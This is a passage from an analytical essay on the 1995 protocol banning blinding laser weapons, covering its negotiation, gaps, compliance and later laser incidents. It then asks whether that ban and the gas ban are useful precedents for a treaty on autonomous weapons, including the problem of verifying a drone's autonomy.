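Now suppose the soldier is using ordinary binoculars. They have no sensor to overload, and the glass lets the beam through, so the laser doesn't damage them. But they gather more light than the naked eye and concentrate it on the retina, so the laser blinds the soldier.

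Arkin thought that the letter of the protocol allowed this, since it prohibited only lasers used against the naked eye. Doswald-Beck and Peters answer that the blinding cannot be "incidental" when it is the only thing the laser does. This reading of Article 3 is convincing, but it does not fully settle whether the weapon is illegal. Article 3 is an exemption, and an act that falls outside it is illegal only if another article prohibits it. Article 1 does not clearly cover a weapon designed to blind people only through binoculars and gunsights. Such a weapon would be hard to build, however, because a beam that blinds through binoculars at several kilometres can also blind the naked eye at a shorter distance. A government would have to argue that it had not designed the weapon to have this second effect.

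### What the negotiators left out

Ten states wanted to ban production as well as use. Four others objected that a production ban would need verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. Austria proposed that members should at least consult one another about compliance problems, but the conference ran out of time for that too. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that the protocol does not prevent stockpiling or provide for inspections or sanctions.

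The protocol's largest omission was a general ban on blinding as a method of war. Most states would have accepted one, and several declared at the end that they understood the protocol to prohibit deliberate blinding anyway. The American delegation objected even to some of those declarations. In November 1995, W. Hays Parks, who had also drafted the 1988 opinion, argued in an army legal memorandum that the conference had not made it illegal to blind an individual enemy soldier with a laser. After Leahy and Evans protested, Perry rejected this reading in May 1996. He added that the Pentagon did not intend to spend money developing weapons it could not use, although the protocol allowed it to develop them.

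### Whether the ban came before the weapon's use

When Protocol IV entered into force on 30 July 1998, an ICRC press release, reprinted as the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), described it as the first ban since 1868 on a weapon not yet deployed in battle. That description omits the 1899 declaration against gas shells. The comparison with 1868 is also doubtful, because Human Rights Watch says governments were already using exploding bullets when they banned them in 1868.

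Lasers had probably injured soldiers' eyes before 1995 as well. A US military medical intelligence centre thought it "highly probable" that this had happened in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, perhaps because troops had aimed tank rangefinders at people. The centre based this on numerous injury reports and known laser purchases. But in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, Ratnasabapathy (1995) calls the reports of laser weapons in that war unsubstantiated.

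The Gulf War evidence is better but supports less than campaigners claimed. An American soldier was looking through a rangefinder when he saw a red flash from an Iraqi bunker and lost the sight in his left eye. Doctors found damage consistent with a laser burn. The ICRC called him one of the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon, but an Iraqi rangefinder could have caused the injury. The other documented American case followed an exercise among friendly forces.

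Britain had gone further than Iran or Iraq is known to have. In the early 1980s it put a laser on warships to dazzle attacking pilots, and the device reportedly disturbed some pilots' vision during the Falklands War. The British government later said the laser had been meant only to dazzle and no longer existed.

Soldiers had therefore probably suffered laser injuries, and at least one navy had deployed a laser against eyes. There is no good evidence that any army had fielded a weapon designed to blind permanently. Protocol IV was a preemptive ban because such weapons were not yet in general military use, although some hostile use of lasers against eyes had already occurred.

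### Compliance and the spread of dazzlers

The first results were encouraging. The Pentagon ended the LCMS programme on 5 October 1995 and announced the decision a week later, while the conference was still meeting. (Doswald-Beck's article dates the announcement to October 1996, which must be a misprint, since the article appeared that June.) There were also signs that Norinco had withdrawn its laser from the market.

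*Protocole relatif aux armes à laser aveuglantes*, the United Nations' treaty record, lists 111 parties to the protocol. China joined in 1998, Russia and Britain in 1999, and the United States only in January 2009. The latest to join was Trinidad and Tobago, in July 2024. South Korea belongs to the CCW but not to this protocol, and Iran and North Korea are outside the convention, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. In December 2017, members of the International Criminal Court adopted an amendment on blinding lasers to the war crimes article of its statute, according to a United Nations treaty list.

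Dazzlers are the main reason for doubt. A dazzler overwhelms a person's vision for a short time and is supposed to leave no lasting damage, so Article 1 does not prohibit it. But a laser that dazzles someone far away can blind someone close to it. In *HRW Questions US Laser Programs Blinding Laser Weapon Ban Becomes International Law* (1998), Human Rights Watch warned that although the Pentagon had cancelled several blinding lasers, it seemed to be modifying others, including the LCMS, for use as dazzlers. It also cited a US intelligence report that Jordan had imported one. The *Commentary on Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1998) expresses concern about a prediction from two American lawyers that advertising like Norinco's would now cease, since a company can change its advertising without changing the laser. In 2006, *The Army Lawyer*, a US Army legal journal, published an article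 titled "Lasers are Lawful Non-Lethal Weapons".

States still point lasers at one another's crews. In February 2023 the Philippine coast guard said that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded some Philippine sailors with a laser near Second Thomas Shoal in the South China Sea. China replied that its crew had used a hand-held speed detector and a green pointer, and had not aimed them at anyone. In July 2025 Germany accused a Chinese warship of aiming a laser at a German surveillance aircraft over the Red Sea, which China denied. That November, Britain said that the Russian ship *Yantar* had directed lasers at the pilots of an air force plane off Scotland.

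All five countries are parties to Protocol IV, but none of the three that complained appears to have formally alleged a breach. A breach would have been hard to prove, because a complainant would have to show that the laser was designed to cause permanent blindness, and nobody reported any. The incidents also took place outside armed conflict, where the protocol may not apply, although Germany and Britain have declared that they will also apply it outside war.

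### How much the ban explains

No government admits to having a laser designed to blind people permanently. Almost every government that spoke publicly about such weapons already denied having any before the Vienna conference began, so it is hard to credit the protocol with this. These governments evidently expected blinding to look bad even before any treaty prohibited it.

The weapon also had little military value. A laser needs a clear line of sight, and smoke or dust weakens the beam. Its operator cannot easily tell whether he has hit anyone or how far he has missed. Guided weapons could already destroy targets from much farther away. In Somalia in January 1995, General Anthony Zinni, the American commander, had experimental lasers available but forbade his troops to use them, even for dazzling. Perry found little support for blinding among senior officers.

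Apart from any sympathy for the victims, an army that relies heavily on optical equipment has good reason to want blinding lasers banned. The US Marine Corps worried that cheap enemy lasers could make it dangerous for marines to look through their own binoculars. When the Pentagon cancelled the LCMS, it spoke of a chance to stop the proliferation of "a new and dangerous weapon".

Still, the army had ordered the LCMS and wanted thousands more, so low military value alone does not explain why the programme ended five weeks later. The campaign and the approaching conference forced senior officials to decide whether a marginal weapon was worth defending in public, and they decided it was not. The protocol then made it harder for a later government to reverse that choice or sell the weapon abroad. It has had much less effect on lasers that armies found useful. Rangefinders stayed in service and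 dazzlers spread, as the text allowed.

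## How far the two precedents carry over to autonomous weapons

The Pentagon gave up blinding lasers after its officials could find no real need for them. Both sides of the debate over autonomous weapons know that armies do have uses for them, but they disagree about whether this makes the laser ban a poor model or makes a similar ban more urgent.

### The case for following the laser ban

Advocates make their argument most fully in *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum that Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic wrote for CCW delegates in 2015. It draws five parallels between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons, the first being that both raise concerns under the Martens Clause. The European Parliament borrowed the clause's language when it condemned deliberate blinding. Human Rights Watch argues that leaving a decision to kill to a machine, which has no compassion,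 goes against the same principles.

Both weapons also threaten civilians, but autonomous weapons threaten them much more. The memorandum cites a Swiss delegate's remark in 1995 that "nobody had ever lost a war by remaining human".

The parallel most likely to persuade a general is proliferation. The ICRC told the 1995 conference that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Four years earlier, experts had warned that rich countries could keep the weapon to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. An army that expected to face such lasers had a selfish reason to support a ban. In July 2015, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers similarly predicted that autonomous weapons would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

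India and Argentina both wanted a protocol on blinding lasers, although India thought deliberate blinding was already illegal and Argentina saw a gap in the law. States that disagree about how existing law applies to autonomous weapons could likewise agree on a new rule. The laser protocol also did not hold back useful lasers, which now guide weapons and correct eyesight. A ban on autonomous weapons could similarly leave self-driving cars and remotely piloted drones unaffected.

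Advocates cite chemical weapons less often and for narrower purposes. Human Rights Watch mentions the chemical and biological weapons treaties as further evidence that a ban need not stifle civilian technology. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof notes in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015) that other advocates point to the gas ban because most states obey it.

Human Rights Watch admits that the comparison with lasers is imperfect. A blinding laser is one type of device and would not have changed warfare much. Autonomous weapons are a broad class that could start an arms race, and the law of war was written to restrain people. The memorandum concludes that these differences make a ban more urgent. They are good reasons to want a ban, but they do not make one more likely, because armies will want a weapon that could transform warfare.

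Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014) advises delegates not to let military usefulness overshadow the humanitarian issues. It bases this advice on the claim that the negotiators of the laser ban had put military considerations aside, which was not true of the Pentagon, at least.

### Whether the weapons exist yet

In 2015 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons "do not exist yet". Crootof thought they already did. Her definition covered any weapon that could independently select and engage targets using the information it gathered. By that standard, Israel and Britain had autonomous missiles, and China and Russia had sea mines that automatically determined when to release a torpedo. Human Rights Watch meant something more advanced, so the disagreement was partly about how to define the term.

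The evidence from Ukraine is harder to dismiss by arguing over the definition of an autonomous weapon. On 10 June 2026, *New Scientist* reported that Ukraine had tested drones two years earlier that were set to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, whom Tom's Hardware quotes as saying that there was no connection to the drones and that "everything it sees will be killed". Ten drones reportedly took part in what seems to have been a single mission. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Ukraine has not confirmed the test and officially has no such weapons in service. The report therefore depends largely on Kokhanovskyy's account.

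A more common practice is harder to classify. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes routine Ukrainian attacks in which an operator marks an area for a small group of drones to attack. One drone maps the route, and two others carry explosives and determine which of them will strike and when. Under the description that government experts agreed on in September 2026, an attack is not autonomous if a person decides both the specific target and the timing. No person decides the timing in these attacks, so the drones seem to qualify as autonomous, although an operator who marks a single trench has more or less chosen the target.

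Other accounts are more cautious. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that Ukrainian systems do not typically find, select and attack targets entirely on their own. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reaches a similar conclusion from more than a dozen interviews, although one developer interviewed said that both sides already had the capability and were not yet using it widely.

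Together, these reports make the premise of 2015 untenable, but they do not show that armies generally use autonomous weapons against people. A ban on that use could still be preemptive in the way Protocol IV was, since there had been some hostile use of lasers against eyes before that protocol too. There is probably not much time left to adopt such a ban preemptively. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned just before the November conference that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

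### Twelve conditions for a successful ban

Crootof answered the 2015 memorandum in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She had already identified eight features that successful weapons bans tend to share, and the legal scholar Sean Watts had identified seven factors that affect whether states can regulate a weapon. Merging the two lists and removing overlaps left twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed.

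Italics in the table mark Crootof's judgments from 2015. The other entries are inferences from the history of each weapon, and some are debatable.

| Condition that favours a ban | Gas since 1925 | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon is ineffective | *No* | *Not entirely* | *No* |
| Other weapons can do the same job | Mostly | *Yes* | *Often not* |
| It is familiar and well understood | *Yes* | *Yes* | *No* |
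| Earlier rules cover it or something similar | *Yes* | Hardly | *No* |
| It is unlikely to disrupt armies or societies | No | Yes | *No* |
| Armies have not yet adopted it | No | *Yes* | *No* |
| It causes needless injury | Disputed | *Probably* | *Not in itself* |
| It is inherently indiscriminate | Partly | No | *No* |
| It is notorious enough to stir up a campaign | Yes | *Yes* | *Yes* |
| Enough states are committed | Yes, by 1993 | Yes, by late 1995 | *No* |
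| The ban is clear and narrow | *Yes* | *Yes* | *No* |
| Others can identify a breach | Usually | Seldom | *Hardly ever* |

Of the conditions Crootof lists for a successful weapons ban, only the public campaign favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Blinding lasers met most of the conditions, partly because armies could dazzle enemies instead of blinding them. She calls the resulting law "morally bizarre", since a soldier may kill an enemy with a laser but may not use one designed to blind him. She also identifies the main weakness of the memorandum, which is that Human Rights Watch never asks how the differences between the weapons affect governments' willingness to give them up.

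Her judgment that nothing similar has been regulated before seems too quick. A landmine also attacks whoever sets it off, with no further human decision, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines.

Her point about clarity is harder to answer. A treaty that defines autonomy narrowly would let states keep nearly everything they have or plan to build, but states will not join one that defines it broadly. In her longer article, Crootof cites a paradox Nicolas Marsh noticed in very narrow definitions. A ban limited to machines that reason as well as people would prohibit the only machines that might be capable of the judgments campaigners say machines cannot make.

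She would prefer a framework treaty that regulates autonomous weapons, with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation.

### Whether the list fits the history of gas

A ban can work even if states have a use for the weapon. Crootof acknowledges that chemical weapons have proved useful and that their ban is still one of the more effective ones. She cites Price, who denies that low military value explains states' restraint in using gas.

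The condition that armies have not yet adopted the weapon fits gas even less well. No army had gas shells when they were banned in 1899, yet the ban collapsed. By 1925 the great powers had used gas on a huge scale, and the ban agreed that year did better. The 1925 ban seems to have gained more from the experience of gas warfare than the 1899 ban gained from coming before it.

Some of the conditions can also change. The US Army's Chemical Warfare Service made gas more notorious while trying to win support for it. Crootof observes that army manuals now tend to say biological weapons are prohibited because they are indiscriminate, although the prohibition comes from a treaty. She says her original list is not exhaustive and that she did not weigh the features against one another. State commitment is also so close to the outcome she wants to explain that it explains little.

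In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) offer a simpler scheme that fits gas better. They ask whether states want a limit and whether they could keep it. The first depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness. The second depends on how clear the limit is, whether armies can comply in practice, whether they can check on one another, and how many states have to agree. In their view, gas is useful, if only because it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks that make it hard to see and breathe. Most states still refrain because of the suffering it causes and because an enemy might retaliate with gas, which Assad did not have to fear.

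They also find that complete bans last longer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Attempts to restrict submarine warfare and the bombing of cities broke down in wartime, when militaries extended their attacks to prohibited targets. A rule that lets autonomous weapons attack tanks but not people could break down in the same way. But the landmine treaty makes a similar distinction, banning mines that target people but not anti-vehicle mines, and it has held fairly well among its members.

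The gas precedent therefore weakens the case against a ban but does little to support one. The gas ban set a simple limit and drew support from an old disgust at poison. Scharre and Lamberth point out that "no AI" is less clear than "no gas", because people disagree about what AI is and armies will use it for ordinary tasks such as maintenance. "No machines that choose which people to attack" would be clearer, though still harder to check.

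### A function instead of a device

*How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) compares the campaign against autonomous weapons with the earlier ones against blinding lasers and landmines. It concludes that the campaign copied its predecessors too closely and paid too little attention to the fact that autonomy is a function engineers can add to almost any weapon, not a separate kind of weapon.

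The landmine campaign is in some ways a more encouraging precedent than the laser ban, because it won limits on a weapon that armies around the world already used and thought useful. Campaigners collected evidence of civilian injuries, photographed survivors who had lost limbs and disputed the mines' military value. When the CCW produced only a weak agreement, Canada led negotiations outside it, where a two-thirds majority could decide. The talks produced a treaty in 1997 after 14 months, but Russia, China and the United States did not join it.

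Mines and blinding lasers leave recognisable injuries, whereas a person shot by an autonomous weapon has an ordinary bullet wound. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention, but newspapers illustrate it with the Terminator, which makes the problem look like science fiction.

One of Rosert and Sauer's three proposals is to base the case against autonomous weapons on human dignity. They argue that letting a machine decide to kill treats the victim as an object, even if the machine never mistakes a civilian for a soldier. Better technology can therefore overcome the objection that these weapons are indiscriminate, but not the objection from dignity. The dignity argument also supports banning autonomous attacks on people while allowing missile defences. Sceptics can reply that soldiers who fire a shell at a distant trench show their victims no more respect. Crootof also finds no existing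 legal rule against delegating the decision to kill to a machine.

Their second proposal is to require human control instead of banning a device. This avoids defining every possible autonomous weapon, but control is a matter of degree. Two governments could both promise "meaningful" control while one gives its officers ten minutes to approve a strike and the other gives them two seconds. The elements that government experts agreed on in 2026 already take a similar approach, and they leave states considerable room to decide how much control is enough.

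Rosert and Sauer also want campaigners to contest the CCW's consensus rule, which they say the convention does not strictly require. In November 2026, states instead wrote "by consensus" into the new mandate. Løvold reports that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, blamed the rule for "an empty agreement". A majority vote could produce a protocol, but outvoted states would not have to join it.

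In 2020 Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving the CCW because too few states supported a treaty. They counted 30 supporters, well short of the third of all states that scholars think must back a new norm before it spreads quickly. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in November 2026, about half the members of the United Nations, though the two counts may not measure quite the same commitment. The number of supporters is now a weaker reason to stay in the CCW, but the absence of the main military powers is as serious a problem as before.

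### A drone with a switch

Protocol IV prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to blind, even if blinding is only "one of their combat functions". Suppose a new treaty applied the same test to weapons that select and attack people without human intervention. An army has a small armed drone whose camera finds a person and draws a box around him on the operator's screen. The drone normally waits for the operator to press a button before it attacks, but a software setting lets it attack without approval.

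If the manual tells soldiers to use this setting when jamming cuts the radio link, the drone is illegal because attacking without approval is one of its combat functions, even if the army normally leaves the setting off. But the manufacturer could sell the same drone with a manual that reserves the setting for test ranges, then argue that the setting has no combat function.

The manufacturer could also remove the setting, knowing that a programmer could later delete the approval step in an afternoon. On a strict reading, nobody has designed this drone to attack people by itself. A reading broad enough to prohibit it would also prohibit many other armed drones that can recognise targets.

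Scharre and Lamberth recommend that preemptive bans focus on a weapon's intended purpose, as Protocol IV does, because technical details change too quickly. This makes sense, but purpose is easier to hide in software. An engineer can measure whether a laser is strong enough to burn a retina, and Norinco advertised its laser's purpose in a leaflet. A drone that a ban allows and one that it prohibits could have the same camera, computer and explosive, and differ only in their software.

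An inspector with full access could copy the drone's software, look for the setting, read the manuals and ask how soldiers train. She could also fly the drone on a range, cut its radio link and see whether it attacked a dummy. But she could not tell whether the army's other drones had the same software, or whether this one would still have it the next day. Scharre and Lamberth warn that a state could update its weapons after the inspectors left, much faster than it could build new missiles.

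After an attack, an investigator would have even less evidence of whether a drone had acted without human approval. The explosion would probably destroy the drone's own records, and the attacking army would hold any others. If somebody had recorded the radio traffic, a missing signal might suggest that the drone was acting alone, but the operator could have approved the target before losing contact. Even when a weapon is in plain sight, it can be hard to tell whether it is autonomous. Crootof cites conflicting reports about whether South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun could fire without human approval.

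Chemical weapons leave better evidence of their use than autonomous weapons do. After the attack on Douma, OPCW investigators could test samples for traces of chlorine to help establish what had happened, but they then had to work out who was responsible. After a drone strike, investigators might quickly identify the army responsible from the wreckage, but they could not tell from it whether a person had approved the attack. Syria had to deny that it had used gas at all, whereas an army accused of using an autonomous weapon could admit the strike and say that an officer had approved it.

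A treaty can be useful without inspections, since neither Protocol IV nor the 1925 ban on gas provided for them. But the less an army wants a weapon, the less other states need to check its compliance. Scharre and Lamberth suggest monitoring software continuously or building limits into hardware, though states would need better technical methods for either. They also suggest that states worried about swarms could ban all small armed drones. Inspectors could check compliance by looking at the drones, without examining their software, but Ukraine's army relies on small drones and would be unlikely to accept such a ban.

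### Why opponents moved in 1995 but not in 2026

The United States was the main opponent of a laser protocol in early 1995 but no longer objected by the time the conference began. Rosert and Sauer note that it had already promised the Soviet Union in 1989 to avoid dangerous military activities, including the use of blinding lasers. According to Mines Action Canada, other governments that campaigners expected to resist kept quiet at the conference. In November 2026, by contrast, Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate", and the United States asked for a non-binding document.

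The American reversal is evidence that a government can turn against a weapon late in its development, but the Pentagon hardly wanted the device it gave up. Russia is at war with a country that is developing autonomous drones, and a drone that needs no operator can keep fighting after the enemy cuts its radio link. Even if the United States reversed itself again, Russia could block a protocol in the CCW.
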